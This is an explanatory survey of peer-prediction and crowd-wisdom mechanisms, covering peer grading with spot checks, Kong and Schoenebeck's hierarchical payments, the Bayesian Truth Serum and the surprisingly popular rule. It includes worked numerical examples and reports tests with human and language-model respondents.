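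Suppose the instructor uses a scheme that Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013 for people who do several similar tasks. A grader earns a point if her mark matches a colleague's mark on the same essay, and loses a point if her mark on one essay matches the colleague's mark on a different essay. Calling every essay good now earns nothing, because the marks match just as often across different essays. But graders can still earn points by marking on grammar or length. If they all base their "quality" marks on the same feature, they can expect the following scores.

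| Basis for the mark | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Writing | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Graders score highest by marking on length, although an essay's length is unrelated to its quality. Honest marking is also not an equilibrium in this example. If everyone else marks quality honestly, a grader who looks only at the writing matches a colleague's mark 59.6% of the time and scores 0.096, while she would score 0.08 by reading closely and reporting her impression of the quality.

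Gao and colleagues prove that no *universal* mechanism can guarantee that honest, careful grading is the equilibrium that pays everyone best. A mechanism is universal if the instructor can run it without knowing the signal distributions and with any number of graders, as long as there are three or more. Their proof takes two patterns of signals that the mechanism can elicit, one of which pays more. In some class, signals about the superficial feature will follow the better-paid pattern and signals about quality will follow the worse-paid one. The instructor doesn't know which pattern belongs to which feature, so the payments cannot favour quality.

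If careful reading takes effort, the proof is even simpler. Suppose the superficial feature and quality follow exactly the same pattern. Graders then earn the same for reporting either, so they all prefer to report the superficial feature, which takes no effort to observe. The theorem shows that such cases exist for every universal mechanism, but not that every class is one of them. It doesn't cover the 2005 mechanism, whose designer has to know the signal distributions.

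### Checking a few essays instead

An instructor can usually get ground truth for a few essays by having teaching assistants grade them. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using these grades. In both, a teaching assistant grades each essay with some probability, and the instructor rewards graders who agree with the assistant. For the remaining essays, one method uses peer prediction and the other pays every grader a fixed amount.

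With fixed pay, a grader has to weigh only her own effort against the chance of a check. Let *c* be the cost of reading closely and Δ the extra reward that close reading brings on a checked essay. She does best by reading closely, whatever other graders do, once the checking probability reaches

$$p=\frac{c}{\Delta}.$$

If reading an essay closely takes effort that a grader values at 2 points, and it earns the grader 10 extra points when the essay is checked, the instructor must check 20% of the essays.

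Now suppose that the instructor uses peer prediction on the unchecked essays, and that it pays *g* points more when everyone uses the cheap signal than when everyone is honest. The checks must make up for this difference as well as for the effort. Honest grading becomes the better-paid equilibrium only when

$$p\geq\frac{c+g}{\Delta+g}.$$

With *g* equal to 5, the instructor must check 47% of the essays. Checks could also make it worthwhile for a single grader to abandon the superficial equilibrium, where graders agree on superficial features, but Gao and colleagues prove that this takes at least as many checks as the fixed-pay scheme. They conclude that adding peer prediction makes things worse. Their theorem requires that, when effort is no burden to graders and there are no checks, the superficial equilibrium exists and pays more than honesty. They show that mechanisms from a dozen papers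 meet this condition, some only with symmetric scoring rules.

The 2016 model makes the strong assumptions that the superficial signal takes no effort to observe, looks identical to every grader and is unrelated to quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown published a journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019), and a summary under the same title in 2020. In the summary, the superficial signal is correlated with quality, though less closely than the careful one, and graders agree on it more than on their careful judgements. The main conclusions are the same. The summary also argues that students in a large class don't have to settle on one superficial feature, because those who combine several can arrive at similar marks anyway.

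Other designs use the checks more selectively. De Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, arrange students in a tree. The instructor checks the top layer, and comparisons with peers motivate the layers below. According to Gao and colleagues, honesty is then the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough reason to be honest. Each student must know their layer, so the scheme treats students differently from the start. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, let the chance of a check depend on the grades students report, in a model with two possible grades.

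### How far the comparison reaches

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They point out that Gao and colleagues fix the reward on checked essays, although doubling that reward (Δ in the first formula) would halve the number of checks. They also object that the 2016 model adds up payments across essays, whereas a tournament that pays graders by rank usually motivates effort with smaller payments. The theorem also in effect assumes its result, since it applies only to mechanisms under which graders would prefer to agree on superficial features even if careful grading took no extra effort.

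For a given reward, though, the fixed-pay scheme needs no more checks than the combined scheme if the theorem's conditions hold. An instructor also can't raise rewards indefinitely when grading counts for only a small share of the course mark.

Xu and colleagues measured the value of peer prediction as the share of tasks an organiser would have to check to motivate workers equally well. They simulated 50 workers on 500 tasks, with five workers per task and error rates taken from a Mechanical Turk dataset. When workers put in 60% of full effort, simple payments for agreement motivated them better than checking 60% of the tasks. Several payments based on mutual information did slightly worse than checking 50%. At low effort, peer prediction was equivalent to checking a much smaller share of tasks, because each worker's score depended on other workers' noisy answers.

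The simulated workers who made no effort answered at random, so they weren't relying on a shared superficial feature. The simulation therefore supports peer prediction where careless people make independent mistakes, but it doesn't address the objection about superficial features. Xu and colleagues accept that the objection is potentially very strong because some of these features are easy to judge. They give the example of people who rate a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is much easier than working out whether they are true.

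### Paying for what cheap signals leave out

Kong and Schoenebeck try to reward careful grading without any checks. They assume that people with more expertise, or who make more effort, have all the signals that take less effort to get, plus additional ones, and so know what people with less expertise or effort would say. For example, someone who has read an essay closely has also seen its length and grammar.

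They arrange the signals in a hierarchy. In the essay example, length is at the bottom, writing comes next, and quality is at the top. A grader cannot judge quality without also noticing the writing and the length, and each step up costs more effort. Graders report what they saw at each level, and the instructor pays for each level separately:

$$\alpha_l\,I(R;L)+\alpha_w\,I(R;W\mid L)+\alpha_q\,I(R;Q\mid L,W).$$

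Here *R* is everything the grader reports, and *L*, *W* and *Q* are a colleague's marks for length, writing and quality. Each *I* is a mutual information, the α's are weights that the instructor chooses, and the vertical bar means "given". The last term measures how well the grader's report predicts the colleague's quality mark among essays that the colleague marked the same for length and writing. If a grader repeats her writing mark as her quality mark, most of what she reports about quality is already in the colleague's writing mark, and the last term counts only the remainder.

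Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the terms with natural logarithms.

| Grader's effort | Length | Writing, given length | Quality, given length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the instructor paid for the total, a grader who assessed only the writing would earn 0.9190 of the 0.9305 units, or almost 99%. Paying only for the quality column would give that grader 0.0041 units and a careful grader 0.0115, which is 2.8 times as much.

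The quality term is small because quality is hard to judge in this example and the writing is already informative about it. A grader who sees good writing puts the chance of a good essay at 74%. If she reads on and the quality also seems good, the chance rises to 87%. If the quality seems bad, it falls to 55%, so her best guess is still "good". Her impression of the quality can change that guess only when combined with someone else's. When two graders both find the writing good and the quality bad, the chance that the essay is good falls to 41%. Marks for writing alone can be right about quality at most 80% of the time, however many graders provide them, but enough independent impressions of quality can reveal whether the essay is good.

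### Which graders make the effort

The instructor still has to choose the weights. The example has ten graders, whose costs are in the same units as their pay. Reaching the length, writing and quality levels costs 1, 2 and 5 respectively for two of them, and 1, 4 and 10 for the other eight. Kong and Schoenebeck look for the cheapest weights that make careful grading worthwhile for at least two people, so that every careful grader can be compared with another. These weights are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length.

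| Effort | Expected pay | Pay minus cost, two low-cost graders | Pay minus cost, eight high-cost graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | about 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Writing | 1.86 | −0.14 | −2.14 |
| Quality | 5.00 | 0 | −5.00 |

The two low-cost graders read carefully, the other eight do nothing, and the instructor pays 10 in total. The low-cost graders only break even, so in practice the instructor would have to pay them slightly more to make them prefer reading carefully.

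An instructor may not want eight graders to be idle. To pay them enough to judge the writing while the other two still judge quality, the instructor would need weights of about 400 for quality and 10.6 for writing. Each of the eight would then earn 4 and each careful grader 7, raising the total payment from 10 to 46.

### How sensitive the weights are

A weight of 424 magnifies any error in the small quantity it multiplies. If the instructor estimates the quality term for careful graders at 0.0115 but it is really 0.0065, each of them is paid about 2.9 instead of 5.0. Careful grading still costs them 5, so they stop, and nobody grades at all. If the true value is instead 0.005 above the estimate, the instructor overpays each of them by about 2.1.

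The instructor could allow for mistakes by raising the quality weight. Keeping the low-cost graders reading carefully despite an overestimate of 0.005 would take a weight of about 1,250, assuming that graders who assess only the writing still supply 0.0041 units. If the original estimate was right, all ten graders would find careful reading worthwhile, and the instructor would pay about 145 in total, which is more than 14 times the money for five times as many careful readings.

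Errors of this size are likely. If the instructor estimates the quality term from two careful graders' marks on 1,000 essays, chance will typically shift the result by about 0.005. A simple estimate based on observed frequencies also shows information where there is none. A grader who chose all three marks by tossing coins on those 1,000 essays would appear to supply about 0.014 units of information about quality, more than a careful grader actually supplies. Statistical corrections can remove most of this bias, but not the random variation.

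Collusion is a greater danger, and Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their key assumption can fail if graders agree to report a seemingly irrelevant feature, such as the third letter of the third word. Suppose all ten graders base their "quality" marks on such a feature, one that splits the essays in half. The feature is unrelated to their marks for length and writing, so conditioning on those marks doesn't remove it. Each grader then supplies 0.6931 units in the quality column and earns about 294, compared with 5 for careful grading.

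Gao and colleagues' theorem therefore still stands. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honest reporting maximizes a grader's pay whatever the others do, and that putting in the right amount of effort is worthwhile for a grader who expects the others to do the same. They don't prove that this equilibrium pays graders the most. Conditioning protects only against superficial signals that somebody reports or that the instructor can measure. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest collecting these signals by giving some graders only 15 seconds per essay, or by using machine learning. They also suggest treating stereotypes, such as those based on race or sex, as superficial signals, which might make grading fairer.

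### Three versions of the mechanism

The formula needs the mutual information between reports, which an instructor cannot observe directly. Kong and Schoenebeck design three mechanisms that estimate it or replace it with something similar.

| Version | What graders submit | What the instructor must know about the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Many essays, known hierarchy | Marks on at least two essays, and the level of effort behind them | Which features matter and how they are ordered |
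| Many essays, learned hierarchy | Marks on a large batch of essays, all graded with the same level of effort | Nothing in advance |
| Single essay | Marks and forecasts of colleagues' marks | Which features matter and how they are ordered |

Kong and Schoenebeck call all three detail-free because the payment formulas don't contain the signal distributions. But all three need weights high enough to keep at least two careful graders at work, and in the essay example the instructor calculates those weights from the signal distributions and the graders' costs. An instructor who doesn't know these can set a very high quality weight, but may then have to pay the graders a very large amount.

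When the instructor knows the hierarchy, the payment is a variant of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. The instructor takes essays with the same marks for superficial features and compares two graders' quality marks within that group, again subtracting the agreement on different essays. In the essay example, this reverses the earlier ranking. If the colleague is honest, a careful grader now scores 0.062 per essay for her quality marks, while a grader who substitutes her writing marks scores 0.035.

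The proof for this version assumes that marks for the same feature are positively correlated, and that a grader's own mark for a feature predicts a colleague's mark for it as well as everything she knows does. The essay example breaks the second assumption, because a grader's impression of quality also helps to predict a colleague's mark for the writing (0.2259 units, compared with 0.2218 without it). Honest marks still score best in that example.

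The learned version starts from unlabelled sets of marks. The instructor's software groups sets that share a lot of information and treats each group as one feature. It ranks one feature above another if a grader whose main marks belong to the first also supplied marks for the second. This works only if two graders' marks for the same feature share more information than marks for different features.

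The essay example fails this test too. Two careful graders agree on quality 58% of the time, but one grader's quality mark agrees with another's writing mark 59.6% of the time. The software could not reliably pick out the quality marks, so it might apply the large weight to the wrong marks. Honest reporting would still maximize each grader's pay, because the proof of this doesn't depend on correct grouping, but the incentive to read carefully would no longer be secure. Kong and Schoenebeck also assume an unlimited number of essays and leave open how many would be enough in practice.

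With a single essay, the instructor cannot estimate frequencies and instead asks graders to forecast their colleagues' marks. The instructor rewards accurate forecasts using a proper scoring rule and penalizes graders who report the same marks but different forecasts. Careful graders can forecast marks at every level, so they earn more. This version assumes that graders share a common prior and that different signals lead to different forecasts.

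### Experiments with real graders

Kong and Schoenebeck called for real-world tests of their mechanisms, but no classroom trial seems to have followed. Xu and colleagues cite some evidence for the assumption behind the mechanisms, from a 2022 experiment in which people's answers showed a hierarchy of this kind.

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes a classroom experiment by Radanovic and colleagues, in which students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL earned extra credit for grading quizzes under a peer-prediction scheme or one of several alternatives. Peer prediction made the grades more accurate, but the experiment didn't establish whether students worked harder or misreported less. Short quizzes may also have fewer superficial features for graders to agree on than essays do.

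Spot-checking has a longer classroom record. Gao and colleagues report that a spot-checking system they introduced in 2015, which gives a fixed reward for unchecked work, worked well over three years in a large class.

Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018), in *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*, tested a more elaborate scheme on first-year computing students. The instructor secretly includes some already graded papers in each student's pile and uses them to estimate how harsh and how precise the student is. The scheme then corrects the final grades for harshness and gives more weight to precise graders, and students earn a bonus for making the final grades more accurate. One group of 42 students used this scheme, and another group of 27 used the median of the students' marks, as the online course platform Coursera does.

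Both groups competed for prizes based on their total scores, and by the third round both were marking their classmates down by about 15% of the available marks. The median rule gave 4 of 27 answers too low a grade, while the scheme with graded papers gave only 1 of 42 a wrong grade. The advantage seems to come from correcting for harshness rather than from closer reading. Students under the new scheme marked more precisely than the median group in the first two rounds but less precisely in the third.

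Graders can also be swayed by superficial features without meaning to be. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) considers honest reviewers who unconsciously favour papers with long proofs. It proposes correcting the scores afterwards, which assumes that the bias is predictable. A bonus for effort might not reduce the bias, because these reviewers may believe they are already judging quality.

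## Quiz questions: finding experts by asking what others will answer

To find people who know an answer that most of the crowd gets wrong, a quiz organiser can ask everyone for their own answer and a forecast of what others will answer. Kong and Schoenebeck's single-essay mechanism uses similar forecasts.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate this with a puzzle in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, slides for a 2026 conference talk. A coin of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a fixed coin of radius 3 until it is back where it started. How many times does it rotate? The correct answer is 4. The small coin's centre stays 4 units from the large coin's centre, so it travels 8π, and a rolling coin of radius 1 turns once for every 2π that its centre moves. The obvious but wrong answer is 3, which comes from dividing the large coin's circumference by the small one's. According to Qiu and colleagues,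 the puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance test, and its setter got the answer wrong.

Suppose 30% of a large crowd answer 4. They know the puzzle is a trap, so they predict that 75% of people will say 3. The other 70% answer 3 and predict that 90% will agree with them. The average prediction for "4" is then 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10%, or 14.5%. The 30% who give that answer are about twice the predicted share, which makes it "surprisingly popular".

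The experts here have seen the tempting answer, as the others have, but they also know what is wrong with it. The organiser doesn't need to know in advance how many experts there are or how often the others choose the tempting answer, because the predictions supply a benchmark. The designer of the 2005 mechanism had to calculate that benchmark from known signal distributions.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

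Dražen Prelec introduced a payment based on this comparison in 2004 and called it the Bayesian Truth Serum. Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of people who answer *k*, and let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share. A person who answers *k* and predicts the shares $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

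The first term is the *information score*, which is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second is the *prediction score*, a logarithmic scoring rule for the forecast. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the positive weight α.

With α equal to 1, the puzzle gives these scores.

| Answer | Actual share | Mean prediction (geometric) | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
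|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 13.2% | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 70% | 85.2% | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The people who answer 4 score higher on both parts. At this value of α, the crowd's scores always add up to zero, so those who answer 4 gain what those who answer 3 lose. A crowd therefore can't raise its total score by agreeing on an answer, though it could under the 2005 mechanism.

People in this example expect to score best by answering honestly, even though "4" scores so well. Someone who believes the answer is 3 doesn't know that 4 will turn out to be surprisingly popular. The example's predictions are those of ideal reasoners who all start from the same three beliefs: that 4 has a probability of about 0.32 of being right, that 30% of people would answer 4 if it were right, and that about 3% would if it were wrong. Someone whose own reasoning leads to 3 then thinks 4 has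 about a 25% chance of being right. If 4 is wrong, hardly anyone else will say it, and its information score will be −1.16. Weighing both possibilities, she expects a score of −0.66 for saying "4" and 0.01 for saying "3". Someone whose reasoning leads to 4 is 81% sure of it and expects 0.45 for "4" and −0.15 for "3".

This argument depends on the common prior, though the organiser doesn't have to know what it is. Without one, a respondent might believe the answer is 3 but have seen a popular video claiming it is 4, and think few other respondents know about the video. She would then expect "4" to be more common than the crowd predicts, so she would do better by answering "4", even though she thinks it is wrong.

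Honesty is also an equilibrium only if the group is large enough. In a small group, one person's answer and forecast noticeably change the averages that determine her own score. Witkowski and Parkes describe a "robust" version that works with as few as three people when there are two possible signals, though it still needs a common prior. To remove that requirement, they ask each person to forecast another's signal both before and after receiving her own, and infer her signal from the direction her forecast moved. A travel site can do this by asking guests before and after their stay, but it is harder in a quiz, where people may know their answer as soon as they read the question.

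### Choosing an answer instead of paying for one

Lehmann (2024) reviews mechanisms of this kind and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions for a simpler purpose. Their "surprisingly popular" rule involves no payments, and the organiser accepts the answer that is more common than people predicted.

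One of their examples is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if the statement were false and 90% if it were true. People who know these figures but aren't sure whether the statement is true will predict a share between 60% and 90%. Since the statement is false, the actual share is 60%, so "yes" is less common than predicted and "no" is more common. The same reasoning applies to any question with two answers, as long as respondents are ideal reasoners and the crowd is very large.

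Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them what others will answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone can't determine which answer is correct. They show this with two imaginary questions that have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia (the real capital of South Carolina) |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
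| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

With more than two options, several answers can be more common than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues multiply each answer's share of the vote by a sum of ratios, one for each possible answer. Each ratio divides the share that an answer's supporters predict for another answer by the share that the other answer's supporters predict for theirs. In the coin puzzle, people who answer "4" predict that 75% will answer "3", while people who answer "3" predict that only 10% will answer "4". The result is 0.3 × (1 + 0.75/0.10) = 2.55 for "4" and 0.7 × (1 + 0.10/0.75) = 0.79 for "3", so the method selects "4". It requires that the people who choose an answer consider it more probable than anyone else does.

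### Capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in four domains, counting an item again when a different group answered it.

| Domain | Respondents | Items | Result compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people from MIT | 50 per group | 48% fewer errors |
| General knowledge | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 | 14% fewer errors |
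| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 | More accurate after correcting for chance |
| Prices of artworks, above or below $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students | 90 per group | More accurate after correcting for chance |

Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

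The state capital questions were close to an ideal case because each statement named the state's most populous city, so the tempting mistake was always the same and informed people could easily foresee it. On the general knowledge questions, 81% of the average predictions were between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% in the other studies. Predictions that close to an even split rarely overturn a majority.

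In the art study, almost everyone leaned towards low prices. This was sensible for each person, since most artworks are cheap, but a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it cost more than $30,000, and a majority of professionals said so only 10% of the time. Because the professionals also predicted few high estimates, the surprisingly popular rule in effect accepted a high price once about 25% of them voted for it.

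Respondents in these studies received a flat fee, a bonus for accuracy, a donation to charity or nothing, so nobody could earn more by misleading the organisers. The results therefore show that the rule can find good answers when respondents answer honestly. For controversial topics, where someone might enter a falsely low prediction to help a favourite answer win, Prelec and colleagues recommend adding Bayesian Truth Serum payments.

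### Levels of reasoning

A person who knows that the coin rotates four times has usually thought of 3 first, so she can guess what others will say. Someone who has only thought of 3 can't easily predict that others will say 4, because she would have to find the flaw in her own reasoning, and then she would probably change her answer. Kong and Schoenebeck's hierarchical payment for essay graders relies on the same asymmetry.

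Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) use it to rank answers in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*. People write any answer they like, then name one or more answers that others might give, which is easier than estimating percentages. The organiser doesn't need to know the plausible answers beforehand, as she would for a multiple-choice question.

In one of their examples, 30% of people think carefully and answer 4. The other 70% think quickly; four in five of them answer 3, and the rest answer 6. Careful people base half their predictions of others' answers on careful thinking and half on quick thinking, but quick people can imagine only quick thinking. The table shows the share of people who give each combination of answer and prediction.

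| Own answer | Predicts 4 | Predicts 3 | Predicts 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 0% | 44.8% | 11.2% |
| 6 | 0% | 11.2% | 2.8% |

People who answer 4 sometimes predict 3 or 6, but nobody who answers 3 or 6 predicts 4. To detect this pattern, the ranking algorithm compares the possible orders of the answers, using the same order for rows and columns, and keeps the one with the largest sum of squared entries on and above the diagonal. Here 4 must come first. The answers 3 and 6 tie, which is correct because both come from quick thinking.

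When Kong and colleagues gave a version of the puzzle to real people, mostly students at leading Chinese universities, 134 answered 3 and 16 answered 4, but the algorithm still ranked 4 first. The researchers compared the algorithm's top answer with the most common answer for each of 152 questions.

| Subject | Questions | Top-ranked answer correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
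| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 36 | 34 |

The algorithm halved the number of wrong answers, from 36 to 18. On a question about the river between China and North Korea, it found the correct answer even though only three people gave it and 74 gave the most common wrong one. The algorithm was right more often when the answers closely fitted the assumed hierarchy, so an organiser can use the fit as a rough guide to how far to trust the result.

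The hierarchy doesn't have to be complete, because the algorithm requires only that less sophisticated people never anticipate more sophisticated answers. In a probability puzzle about a taxi, people who gave the correct answer of 41% anticipated the famous mistake, 80%, but not the less common mistakes of 12% and 20%. People who answered 80% did anticipate those two.

However, the ranking measures who can predict whose answers, and a person can predict the standard answer without having a better one. Someone with an elaborate but mistaken theory usually knows what most people think, while most people may never have heard of the theory. The results suggest that such cases were uncommon on ordinary quiz questions, but they could be more common on disputed topics.

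### When the second question misleads

Experts may misjudge the crowd. If the 30% who answer 4 find the puzzle easy and predict that 90% of people will agree with them, the average prediction for "4" rises to 34%. That is more than the 30% who gave that answer, so the organiser wrongly chooses 3. This happens whenever the solvers predict a share above about 77% for their own answer. Experts therefore have to know both the answer and how hard others find the puzzle, and long experience may make that difficulty harder to judge.

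If the crowd contains no experts, the rule can pick a random mistake. Suppose nobody solves the puzzle, and 95% answer 3 while 5% answer 5 because of a slip. If people predict on average that only 2% will answer 5, then 5 is surprisingly popular. The ideal respondents in the theory know how common every answer will be, including slips, but real people may not think of slips. Kong and colleagues discard answers given by one person or by no more than 3% of respondents. This removes many slips, but it would also remove a lone expert's answer. Even ideal respondents can only find the answer that best fits their evidence, so Prelec and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether something is likely "given current evidence".

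The rule is less reliable in small groups. If each person has a 30% chance of being a solver and predictions are as before, "4" is surprisingly popular in a group of ten only if at least two people solve the puzzle. The rule therefore fails about 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% in a group of 30. Majority vote does far worse on this question, because more than half of a group of ten answer 4 only about 5% of the time. The rule has less advantage over majority vote on questions without a trap. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, majority vote was already right 86% of the time, and a study with 30 people and 50 questions detected the rule's advantage only about 40% of the time.

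Respondents can also take only one of the two questions seriously. Prelec and colleagues point out that people who answer honestly but predict an even split move the result towards majority opinion. In the coin puzzle, the organiser would choose 3 if more than about 44% of each group did this.

The reverse behaviour is more harmful. Qiu and colleagues describe a simple rule for two people, Alice and Bob, in which Alice counts as the better expert if she predicts Bob's answer and he fails to predict hers. If the organiser rewards people this way, Alice can predict Bob honestly but choose her own answer at random so that it is hard to predict. The Bayesian Truth Serum discourages this in a large, honest crowd because it rewards answers that are more common than expected, and an answer that is hard to predict may not be more common than expected. A solver who picks between 3 and 4 by tossing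 a coin has an expected information score of 0.15 instead of 0.45.

An organiser who only selects answers has no such protection. Suppose the puzzle had no trap and the correct answer was 3, so that about 3% of people answered 4 and, on average, people predicted that 10.5% would. If a fifth of the respondents chose between 3 and 4 at random without changing their predictions, the share answering 4 would rise to 12.6%, above the average prediction, and the organiser would reject the correct answer.

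### Language models as respondents

These rules have mostly done poorly in tests on language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for yes-or-no answers and for predictions of how the vote would split. They sampled each model 25 times, giving 125 votes per question, and tried five ways of combining the votes on four sets of questions. Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor any other method was consistently more accurate than asking a model once. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training, every method performed at chance.

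On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. That figure needs some caution because the yes-or-no subset was small, and the exam's compilers had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, which left an unusual number on which models go wrong together. On the other sets, choosing the opposite answer did no better than chance. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the correct ones, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that panels of models rarely include a minority that knows the answer and expects to be outvoted.

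In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models judge 871 code review items. The surprisingly popular rule and every version of the Bayesian Truth Serum that Liu tried were about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote. A panel of four is far smaller than the theory requires, and Liu also attributes the result to the models' shared training data. The truth-serum scores did reduce the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by 21 to 32%, because they made the panel less overconfident.

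*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers to a whole set of questions to estimate how well one model's answer predicts another's, instead of asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the surprisingly popular rule was 79.9% accurate and majority vote 85.1%. To explain why, the paper gives an example in which two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied, and the rule picks the guessers' answer because the accurate models' answers were predictable from each other. The paper therefore reverses part of the calculation, which raises accuracy in the simulation to 90.5%.

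Their finding doesn't apply directly to the original rule. They shuffle the answer options and use the same estimates for every question, so the estimates can't show that a particular question is a trap, as a human expert's prediction can. Their gains on real data were modest. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the reversed rule scored 90.0% with four models, compared with 89.3% for majority vote and 91.0% for the best single model.

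Shared mistakes also affected marking. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments. All three gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few, and combining their marks did not reliably improve accuracy. One of the four methods for combining them was loosely based on the surprisingly popular rule. However, it chose the mark to which the models gave the highest average probability, without checking whether that mark was more common than predicted, so it hardly tested the rule itself.

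Using models from different developers may not make their mistakes independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35.

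## Crowd labelling: when the raters' signal distributions are unknown

Companies and researchers pay online crowds to label tweets, web pages and photographs, often without knowing how accurate the raters are or how much they differ. A quiz organiser can avoid needing this information by asking people to forecast one another's answers. However, *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* argues that organisations are more likely to adopt schemes that ask only for labels, because forecasts need a cumbersome form and people reason badly about probabilities. The designer of a labels-only scheme has to assume the raters' signal distributions or estimate them from the labels.

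An expert in this setting is usually a rater with more accurate signals. Raters can also differ in taste or in how they use the labels, so two careful raters may disagree.

### What a wrong assumption costs

The 2005 mechanism's forecasts for the review panel, 0.8 after "good" and 0.4 after "bad", are based on the assumption that each reviewer recognises 80% of sound proposals. If the true figure is 55%, a reviewer who saw "good" believes that her peer will say "good" with probability 0.55. She expects a score of 0.690 for reporting honestly and 0.730 for falsely reporting "bad", so she does better by lying.

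The size of the loss follows from the squared-error formula. Let *p* be her true belief, *h* the forecast that the designer attaches to her honest report, and *l* the forecast attached to the lie. The term for her own uncertainty cancels, and honesty pays more than lying by

$$(p-l)^2-(p-h)^2 = 2(h-l)\left(p-\frac{h+l}{2}\right).$$

She therefore does better by being honest only if her true belief is nearer to *h* than to *l*. Here the difference is 2 × 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.6) = −0.04.

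The designer's margin for error is half the gap between the two forecasts, which is 0.2 on the panel. In Miller and colleagues' product example, the forecasts are about 0.71 and 0.54, so the margin is less than 0.09. The margin is therefore smallest when raters' signals are only weakly related.

On the panel, the mistake can make the reports uninformative. A reviewer who saw "bad" thinks there is a 0.38 chance that her peer will say "good", so she still prefers to say "bad". If all the reviewers know the true figure of 55% and follow their incentives, they will all say "bad" about everything.

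The two-format weather mechanisms of Han and colleagues have a similar weakness. Suppose the prior probability of sun is 0.5 and the centre counts a non-expert's "sunny" as a probability of 0.7, but non-experts are right only 55% of the time. A non-expert who saw "sunny" expects another non-expert to say the same with probability 0.505. She earns ln 1.16 if they match and ln 0.84 if they don't, so an honest "sunny" has an expected payment of −0.011. If she poses as an expert and reports the prior of 50%, she earns exactly 0.

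The mutual-information mechanism also compares her with an expert. The table adds the two comparisons, again assuming that experts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Non-experts' true accuracy | Honest "sunny" | True probability in the experts' format | 50% in the experts' format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.026 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 70%, as assumed | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.135 | 0.187 | 0 |

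An error in either direction breaks the tie between the two formats and leads non-experts to choose the experts' format. The centre can still use a forecast of 55%, although it will mistake the forecaster for an expert. But she earns only 0.001 more by stating 55% than by stating 50%, so she has little reason to work out the right number, and a forecast of 50% gives the centre no information.

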